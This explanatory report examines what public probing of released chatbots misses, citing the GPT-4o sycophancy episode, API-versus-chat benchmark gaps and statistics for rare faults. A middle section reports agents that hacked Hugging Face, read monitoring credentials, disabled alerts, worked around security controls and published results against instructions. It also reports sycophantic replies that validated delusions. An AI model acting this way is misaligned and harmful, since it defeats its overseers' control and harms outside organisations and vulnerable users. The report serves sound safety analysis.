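# What public probing of released chatbots cannot reveal

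## How public probing finds chatbot faults, and where it can fail

Public probing is the unorganised testing of a released chatbot by its users. Current chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can respond to almost any request, so before release their makers can test only a small part of what the public will later ask. After release, users come across strange, wrong or harmful answers and post them on social media and forums. Sometimes these posts attract enough press attention that the company changes the product.

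Public probing has caught serious faults that companies' own tests missed, and it costs the companies very little. That gives them a reason to release a system first and fix what users find, but whether this is wise depends on which faults users can find.

### Everyday algorithm auditing

Researchers described public probing before ChatGPT existed. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses its title phrase for the ways ordinary users detect, understand and interrogate problematic machine behaviour during day-to-day use of a system. It covers 15 cases from areas such as web search, translation, credit scoring and online reviews. Some of the users were experts who found a fault while doing something else, and others knew nothing about algorithms.

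One of the cases began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a Zoom call to show that Zoom had trouble recognising the face of a Black colleague. Twitter automatically cropped wide images for its previews, and the preview showed only the user, who is white. He flipped the image and got the same result. Other users then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the algorithm might be responding to McConnell's red tie, so the tester swapped the ties, and McConnell appeared again. Twitter had said that it tested the system for bias before using it.

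Shen and colleagues divide such audits into four phases: a user notices something, raises awareness, forms and tests hypotheses with others, and in the best case obtains a remedy. Many audits stop early. In January 2019 another user had noticed that the same cropping algorithm cut off the heads of two women in a group picture and kept those of the two men, but few people joined in and little came of it. The attention an audit receives is also a poor guide to whether the fault is real. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every item discovered that the site still calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. They could communicate only through hotel reviews, and the case drew little publicity, although the site later lowered its minimum score. Business owners on Yelp, who had a discussion forum, generated much publicity and almost 700 lawsuits over an alleged bias that they never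 proved.

Users can still find faults that specialists miss. Shen and colleagues point out that developers fail to foresee some situations, and that some auditors lack the background to recognise a harm when they see it. They cite a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

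Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) later studied who does what in these audits. Their paper, *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, analysed 17,984 tweets about four cases: Twitter's cropping; ImageNet Roulette, an art project that attached labels to people's photographs; Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as old European paintings; and the Apple Card, a credit card that seemed to give women lower limits than their husbands. They sorted the tweets into five roles: proposing an explanation, collecting evidence, passing on information, adding context, and "escalation", which mostly means reacting with emotion. They coded 1,800 tweets by hand and used a classifier for the rest, so each role's share is approximate.

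Very little of this activity resembled testing. Explanations made up less than 6% of the tweets in every case. In the cropping case, 69% of tweets were escalation, and in the Apple Card case, 85% passed on information. Evidence was common only in the two cases where users could upload a photograph and share the result. The median participant posted once. The people whose posts spread most widely were generally not those who posted most, and they tended to have many more followers.

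Those followers seem to matter. Twitter dropped its cropping algorithm in May 2021, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation into the Apple Card within days of the first complaint (it eventually found no unlawful discrimination). Portrait AI, by contrast, attracted no celebrities and few news articles. Users kept posting evidence that the app turned people of colour white, but at the time of the study its developer had apologised in the app's description and had not fixed the fault. Li and colleagues chose highly visible cases, so we cannot tell from their data how many faults attract one or two posts and then no further attention.

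### Red teams, public exercises and bounties

Companies also recruit people to look for faults, a practice called red teaming that is easy to confuse with public probing. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with its developers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises. Some used hand-picked specialists, some used crowds of paid workers or visitors to a live event, and some used language models to attack other language models.

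A crowd at a live event differs from the public because the organisers choose its task and how much time it has. These choices affect what the crowd finds. Feffer and colleagues report that participants with little time kept returning to areas where harmful output was easy to produce, so harder areas could go untested. The findings may also stay private. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises.

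A bug bounty rewards people for reporting a flaw to a system's maker instead of selling or exploiting it. Twitter adapted the idea in 2021, after the cropping affair, by publishing its cropping code and inviting people to submit evidence of bias. OpenAI later held a feedback contest for ChatGPT. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners from nine technology companies that had tried to involve users in this way. The practitioners wanted help with their teams' blind spots, but found it hard to recruit people with the relevant experience and to guide them without passing on those blind spots. They also had trouble counting the answers, because a majority vote can hide a bias that only a minority of users can notice.

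Public probing has no brief, deadline or entry requirement, and its results are public from the start. Users therefore try things that no organiser would have thought to include, but nobody has the job of checking what they left untested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Public probing of chatbots has had its clearest success with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

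Users noticed that an update had made ChatGPT sycophantic. CNN (2025) described one who told ChatGPT that, in a version of the trolley problem, they had put a toaster ahead of some cows and cats. ChatGPT replied that this was not wrong, just revealing. Another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you." Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a similar post on Reddit; OpenAI declined to comment on that case. Some people tested the model on purpose. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

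According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early usage and user feedback for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around five days passed between the first users receiving the update and the end of the rollback. Nolan (2025) reported the complaints in Fortune on the Tuesday, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*. The next day, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

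In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. Readers cannot tell from this account how much the public posts contributed, because OpenAI was also looking at feedback and usage signals that outsiders cannot see.

In its longer review, OpenAI is unusually frank about its own tests. Results were generally good in both the offline evaluations, in which a model answers prepared sets of questions, and the A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the new version despite their unease because the other results were favourable. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and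 was researching related problems. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI believes the update had become sycophantic partly because its training gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests also relied on users' reactions, which partly explains why the public did better than the tests at finding the fault. A person who receives a compliment may well approve of it, but someone else who reads it in a screenshot, under a message about abandoning medication, is much more likely to see the problem.

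The success was also partial, because users exposed the crudest form of the behaviour in less than a week but a less obvious form had already been around for longer. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary written shortly afterwards, noted that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while and that the April update had made this much worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a later New York Times investigation, which identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The update was live for only a few days, so not all of these cases should be attributed to it.

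Sycophancy has also persisted. Willison quotes figures published in 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality. These figures are for another company's model, so they don't show whether ChatGPT improved, but they do show that sycophancy can be fairly common in some kinds of conversation without being as obvious as it was in April 2025.

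### The discovery chain

The GPT-4o fault became public knowledge through a series of events. The discovery chain, a term coined for this reference, is a way of listing them. It overlaps with the phases that Shen and colleagues describe but starts earlier, before anyone has noticed anything.

| Step | What has to happen | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Someone outside the company uses the system | ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users |
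| Trigger | A user's input brings out the fault | Ordinary personal messages were enough |
| Recognise | The user sees that something is wrong | The praise was often absurd |
| Connect | The user traces the problem or harm to the model | The flattery was in the reply itself |
| Tell | The user is able and willing to make it public | A screenshot was easy to share |

For any given fault, the last four steps give a rough rate:

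**public reports per day = times triggered per day × share recognised × share connected to the model × share told**

Reach has no separate term because the first term already accounts for it. The public triggers faults zero times a day in a system it cannot access.

As an illustration, suppose that users trigger a fault 10 times a day, one user in 100 recognises it, everyone who recognises it connects it to the model, and one in 100 of those users posts about it. That gives 10 × 1/100 × 1 × 1/100 = 0.001 posts a day, or one post in about 1,000 days (nearly three years), during which users will have met the fault about 10,000 times. With the same shares and a million triggers a day, there would be 100 posts a day, and the fault would probably be in the news within a week.

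The result is an average, so the first post could come much sooner or later. One post also may not be enough, as the users of Portrait AI found. The detection lag, the time between the first harm and the day people outside the company learn of it, can therefore be longer than calculated.

Because the terms multiply, one very small term is enough to keep a fault hidden, however many people use the chatbot. Faults that public probing misses for the same reason form a failure class. Some faults are in models that a company uses only internally, which the public cannot access. Others appear only with inputs that few users ever type. Plausible errors are easy to miss. A slow change in someone's beliefs or habits is difficult to trace to a chatbot. People may also keep quiet about a fault because it is painful or because publishing it would be dangerous.

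Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that a single example can establish from faults that require a comparison. One screenshot is enough to show that a chatbot praised somebody for stopping medication. But if a chatbot gives slightly worse advice to one group of people than to another, each person sees only their own answer, so somebody has to collect many answers before anyone can report the fault.

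The steps in the formula are also not independent. Each share has to describe the people who got through the previous steps, and they may be quite unlike the average user. Suppose half of all users would spot the fault in the example if somebody showed it to them. Using that figure, one would expect a post every 20 days. But if the people whose conversations trigger the fault recognise it only one time in 100, the wait is again about 1,000 days. The dependence can also shorten the wait. Once a few posts have circulated, other users know what to look for, and some will try to trigger the fault deliberately, as happened with GPT-4o. This helps only with faults that somebody has already reported.

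Public probing can miss sycophancy because the users who most want a flattering answer have the least reason to question it. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails about ChatGPT in March 2025, weeks before the update. The senders wrote that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had, and they were not complaining. The Times published its account of the emails in November.

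## Behaviour in agents, company systems and internal use that the public never sees

The GPT-4o episode happened in a chat window that anyone could open. Companies also run the same models, and sometimes more capable ones, where the public has no access. When a fault occurs there, the public cannot take the first step of the discovery chain, reach, even if any user would recognise the fault at once.

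### Settings that outsiders cannot open

Many businesses use language models without a chat window. Their software sends text to the model through a programming interface (API) and receives an answer that it can pass to another program. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims. A claimant receives a letter refusing payment, but never sees the insurer's instructions or the model's output, and may not know that a model was involved. If the model misreads one kind of medical report, thousands of people could lose money without any of them having a model's answer they could post publicly.

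The insurer's employees can see more, but confidentiality clauses may stop them from publishing it, and a useful screenshot would probably contain a customer's medical details. Some business contracts also provide for zero data retention, meaning the model's provider does not keep prompts and answers after handling them. Customers have good reasons to ask for this, but if someone later suspects a fault, the provider cannot review the conversations, and the only evidence is whatever the customer kept.

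Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, code or email. They are hard to observe even when the public can use them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may work alone for hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI says each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A person who checks only the finished work may not notice.

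The public has the least access to internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model inside the company, often before or without releasing it. Outsiders cannot try such a model and may not know that it exists.

### Differences between the chat window and the programming interface

Public probing would still reveal some of this behaviour if a model acted the same way wherever people used it. Researchers often measure a model through the API, and readers make a closely related assumption when they take the scores to describe the chatbot. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* by putting the same questions to both the API and the chatbot.

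The researchers compared seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini between March and May 2026, using nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six cover general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense. The other three measure social bias, sycophancy and the reliability of a model's factual knowledge. The researchers asked each system each question five times by each route. They used a fresh browser session and a new chat every time, turned off memory and chat history, and disabled web search and other tools where they could. They submitted each question by both routes within seconds of each other, in case a company changed its model in between.

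All seven systems scored better through the API than in the chat window. The gap averaged 3.4 percentage points. It was smallest for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking, at 1.9 points, and largest for GPT 5.4 Thinking, at 4.6. For comparison, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points when the researchers tested both through the API. Answers were also slightly more consistent through the API, where two attempts at the same question agreed 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the chat window.

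Some of the individual gaps were much larger. The sycophancy benchmark uses posts asking whether the poster was wrong in a personal dispute. Each post has a second version with the moral positions reversed, and a model that sides with the poster both times counts as sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API than in the chat window, and Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored 19 points better. Measuring sycophancy only through the API would badly underestimate how much of it ordinary users of those two chatbots encounter.

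The cases in which the API did worse matter more for public probing. On the social bias benchmark, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9% in the chat window and 91.5% through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 90.8% and 92.8%, so which model did better depended on the route. A business that relied on chatbot users' experience could have chosen the more biased model for its own software, although the difference would have been small. Across all nine benchmarks, the correlation between the seven systems' chat and API rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation was weakest when the systems had nearly equal scores, so part of the reordering is to be expected.

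Wang and colleagues could not establish what causes the gap. Chatbots have hidden system prompts, so the researchers added publicly circulating copies of these to their API requests. The API's answers then became about as inconsistent as the chatbot's, but the average difference in accuracy, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings for randomness and the amount of reasoning did not explain the gap either. The chatbot and the API may even use different versions of a model, as companies do not generally disclose which version produces a chatbot's answer. If so, chatbot users are testing a different product from the one that businesses buy.

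A gap of three or four points would not hide a gross failure, and a model that gives plainly dangerous advice in the chat window will probably give some of it elsewhere. But the experiment compared chatbots with a bare API. A finished business product adds its own instructions, documents and tools, which are not tested when people probe the public chatbot.

Two people using the same chatbot may see different behaviour. Wang and colleagues switched personalisation off, but they cite a 2025 paper, whose first author is also named Wang, that examined its effects. It found that the same prompt could produce different answers in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions than it did when the model had no memory of a user. A real fault that depends on one person's history can therefore fail to appear when other people try to reproduce it.

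### A model that only employees could use

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published a post about a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the company observed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed, and suspended access.

In one case the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Instead, it posted them to the competition's public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, despite restrictions meant to prevent outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which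 another company was testing on the same task.

Outsiders therefore saw the result of this fault, a good training method, and even used it. But nothing in the method showed that a model had published it against instructions, so only someone who knew the instructions could have recognised the fault.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security control stopped its first attempt, it worked around the control and said so in its comments to the user. OpenAI responded to such incidents with new tests, further training and a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines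 for no good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

OpenAI gives no dates for the original incidents, but it had restored access several weeks before it published the post, so the public learned of them at least that long after they happened. The company offers the episode as evidence for limited, monitored use, and its staff did find problems that the tests had missed. But on the day it published the post, OpenAI was discovering that its agents had attacked another company.

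### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy, though it ran with reduced safeguards in these tests. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that only a small number of OpenAI personnel used, as CyberScoop reported. OpenAI did not intend to release that model, and no conversation with ChatGPT could have shown how it behaved.

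OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that reconstructs the events, including several occasions when its staff had seen part of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training leave one another notes on a server for software packages, and some reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees examples around 26 May |
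| 27 June | Agents probe the research network | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to a hacking evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity puts the package server out of service | Staff find that agents had gained administrator control, and take the server offline |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI until 19 July |
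| 11–13 July | Agents break into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service | Hugging Face, which cuts off access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | Agents gain further control of OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compare findings and trace them to the same incident |

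OpenAI (2026) made a public disclosure on 21 July, 56 days after agents first obtained internet access through the package server. The public learned about the May events only three months later, from the August report.

The later steps of the discovery chain can fail inside a company too. In June the staff on call knew that agents were using the package server as a message board, but did not see this as a reason to stop. In July they repaired the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI now concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

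Accounts differ on how OpenAI eventually found out. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company did not notice for a week. California's attorney general has since written that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's own report gives a larger role to its alert of 19 July, though that alert concerned activity in OpenAI's systems and came six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own.

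Outside analysts examined only part of this. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the events of 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The public still depends on OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in May and June.

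Those figures also show why a small group of employees cannot stand in for the public. Few people used the research model, but hundreds of agents could run on it at once and produce far more activity than those people could read. Companies therefore delegate much of the monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony from METR and similar organisations that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

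The agents may be able to interfere with such monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during the July incident they read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, OpenAI also disclosed in October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

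### Incidents that came to light later

Other developers found similar events in their own tests. Axios notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems before release. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The public learned of the earliest of these evaluations about three months after it took place.

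The timing suggests that one public incident can expose others by giving companies a reason to search their records and publish what they find, as Hugging Face's announcement may have done. Some of these faults might have stayed private for longer if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack on it or had not disclosed it.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face. This could have happened without anyone outside OpenAI using a chatbot, and a patient whose records were held behind such a website could not have seen it.

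Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* found that companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised in it to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The known cases are a poor basis for estimating the total number, because an incident becomes public only if an outsider finds traces of it or the company discloses it.

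### California's lawsuit

A state investigation has produced one figure for the incidents that OpenAI knows about. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, in the first lawsuit by a state over the agents' cyberattacks. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state writes that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

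That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the number is right, both public probing and specialist research missed a substantial number of cases. However, IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and without a description of each, nobody outside the company can tell how many resembled the attack on Hugging Face.

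The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants a court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

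Much of the dispute is about information. The California Attorney General says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a small amount of public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. KPBS reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The accusation matters especially for internal deployment, where employees are often the only people who could tell the public anything. California law would not have required disclosure of most of these events, because its threshold for mandatory reports is high, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

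OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Scripps News, that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would continue to share information with the attorney general. The company has published far more about the Hugging Face attack than about most of the other incidents. It began doing so after the victim had made the attack public.

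### When outsiders notice first

Hugging Face's part in the story is also the best evidence that behaviour outside the chat window is not always hidden. Hugging Face had no access to the research model, but it detected the agents because they were acting on its systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports the company's own dates, which show that the agents entered its live systems on 11 July and lost their access on 13 July. Detecting the break-in itself therefore took about two days, less time than for many chatbot faults.

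Public discovery of a fault starts with someone outside the company using the system. With agents, however, people who have never used the system can encounter a fault when the agent turns up on their website or in their accounts. As more agents work on the open internet, more outsiders will be able to notice them, and some independent researchers already have.

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do so because it is a technology company with its own security team, which logged more than 17,000 events during the attack. Even so, The Record reports that when the team tried to analyse these events with leading AI models, safety filters blocked part of the work. The agents also misused an account on another company's storage service and software that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI identified the affected parties in its own investigation.

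A victim can also detect an intruder without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised the agents were its own only after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation, but a victim with poorer records might have had no such evidence to compare.

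Outsiders can notice only behaviour that has effects outside the company. The agents that took control of OpenAI's own servers on 19 July had no outside victim at that point, and a model that ignores instructions while editing internal code or running an experiment may never affect anyone outside. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. When those risks reach an outsider, the first person able to report them is likely to be someone whose systems the agents have already entered.

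## Inputs that few users try

Once the public can use a system, the second step of the discovery chain is trigger, in which someone types the input that brings out the fault. A crowd seems to have its greatest advantage here, because a company may test a chatbot with tens of thousands of prompts, while the public can hold millions of conversations with it every day. But the crowd's size helps less than you might expect from these figures when a fault appears only with a long-tail input, meaning a prompt, language, conversation length or situation that only a tiny share of users ever produces.

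### The chance of meeting a rare fault

Suppose a fault occurs in a share p of all conversations. One conversation avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them shows the fault is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 0.5% chance of appearing when a company tries 50,000 test prompts. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day, and only about one day in 22,000 will pass without it.

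If a company runs n tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if the true rate were 3/n, all n tests would pass only about 5% of the time. For 50,000 prompts the limit is 0.006%, or one in about 17,000. A fault just under that limit could still occur almost 6,000 times a day if users have 100 million conversations daily.

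Larger tests run into the same problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI tests a new model on conversations that users had with an older one. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply. They estimate that they could detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, which would still mean 3,000 cases a day if users had 100 million conversations daily. They also warn that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The formula puts the chance at just under 10%.

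The rule of three applies only when somebody checks every trial, and nobody checks every public conversation. In the earlier example, one in 10,000 people who triggered a fault posted about it. At that rate, 100 million conversations without a post provide only as much evidence as 10,000 checked conversations. We could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that the fault occurs nearly 30,000 times a day.

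### Why the crowd's volume is less than it looks

The formula assumes that trials are independent and equally likely to show the fault. Public conversations meet neither condition. If a million people ask for help with a job application, they test the chatbot thoroughly on job applications and on almost nothing else. People also copy one another, as some did with GPT-4o's flattery, and their copies are unlikely to reveal an unrelated fault.

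Repeating a prompt has some value because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so its answers can vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models without trying to get around their safeguards. When the models always used their most likely words, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These increases are too large to ignore, although another model judged the answers, and even a few mistaken judgments over 10,000 attempts could inflate the totals.

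A crowd that keeps asking a popular question can therefore uncover a rare answer to it, but is much worse at finding faults that depend on how the question is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each request, similar to what ordinary users might type, and found that the probability of a harmful answer could shift by several orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A million people typing the original would have roughly the same chance of getting at least one harmful answer as five people typing the worst rewording.

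A model's failure rate depends on the prompts it receives, so no single rate holds for every user. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate of a behaviour only in relation to a stated distribution of prompts, meaning a rule for how likely each prompt is. Its estimates for extremely long and repetitive answers changed substantially when the distribution changed. The prompts were strings of word fragments selected by a mathematical procedure, so the paper warns against reading the results as rates in real use. In public probing, the distribution is whatever people happen to type, and nobody designed it to cover the ways a chatbot can fail.

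For a fault that appears only with one kind of input, the overall rate is a product:

**overall rate = share of conversations with that input × failure rate for that input**

If one conversation in a billion contains a particular input, and the chatbot fails on that input one time in five, the overall failure rate is one in 5 billion conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the public would trigger the fault about once every 50 days. But each person who typed that input would face a 20% risk of failure, despite the low overall rate.

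### Estimating the faults nobody has seen

A tester who keeps a full record of trials can use it to estimate how much is still missing. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to catch. If many faults have turned up exactly once, there are probably others that have not turned up yet. When each trial shows at most one fault, the Good-Turing estimate is:

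**chance that the next trial shows a new fault ≈ number of faults seen exactly once ÷ number of trials**

Suppose a tester checks 20,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds 40 different faults, 10 of them only once. Dividing 10 by 20,000 gives an estimate that about one conversation in 2,000 would show a fault the tester has not yet seen. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 50,000 conversations a day. We cannot tell from the estimate whether they would involve a few faults or thousands, or how serious the faults would be.

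The method works only if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as the conversations the tester wants to predict. A new model or a new group of users therefore makes the old record a poor guide. Trials are also not independent when users copy one another. If other users had repeated each of the ten single cases, no fault would have a count of one and the estimate would drop to zero, although the unseen faults would be just as common as before. Recording one fault under two names usually makes the estimate too high, and lumping different faults together usually makes it too low. Even in a proper random sample, faults may remain when the estimate is zero.

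Public posts are especially unsuitable for this calculation because people choose which faults to post, and nobody records how many conversations went well, so the number of trials is unknown. At best, the estimate would predict whether the next post will describe something new. Even a deliberate search has a similar weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

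### Forecasting failures from a small test

Developers can learn more from a test by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to predict failures that a test was too small to show. It starts with a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that prompt will show a particular behaviour. If a model gives 1,000 answers to a prompt and two show the behaviour, the elicitation probability is about 0.2%. A tester who asked only once would probably have recorded the prompt as safe.

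Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts is likely to contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a fairly regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, approximately:

**−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)**

Here c and k are constants that the tester estimates by fitting a line to the ten highest values in the test, after putting them on a suitable logarithmic scale. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

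| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The two measured probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4. The second exponent is two-thirds of the first, so multiplying the exponent by two-thirds again gives a forecast of 10^−2.67, and doing so once more gives 10^−1.78. A prompt set 100 times as large as one that looked harmless in the test would probably contain a rather dangerous prompt.

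Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each substance. For most of the experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the tested model's word probabilities, because this takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

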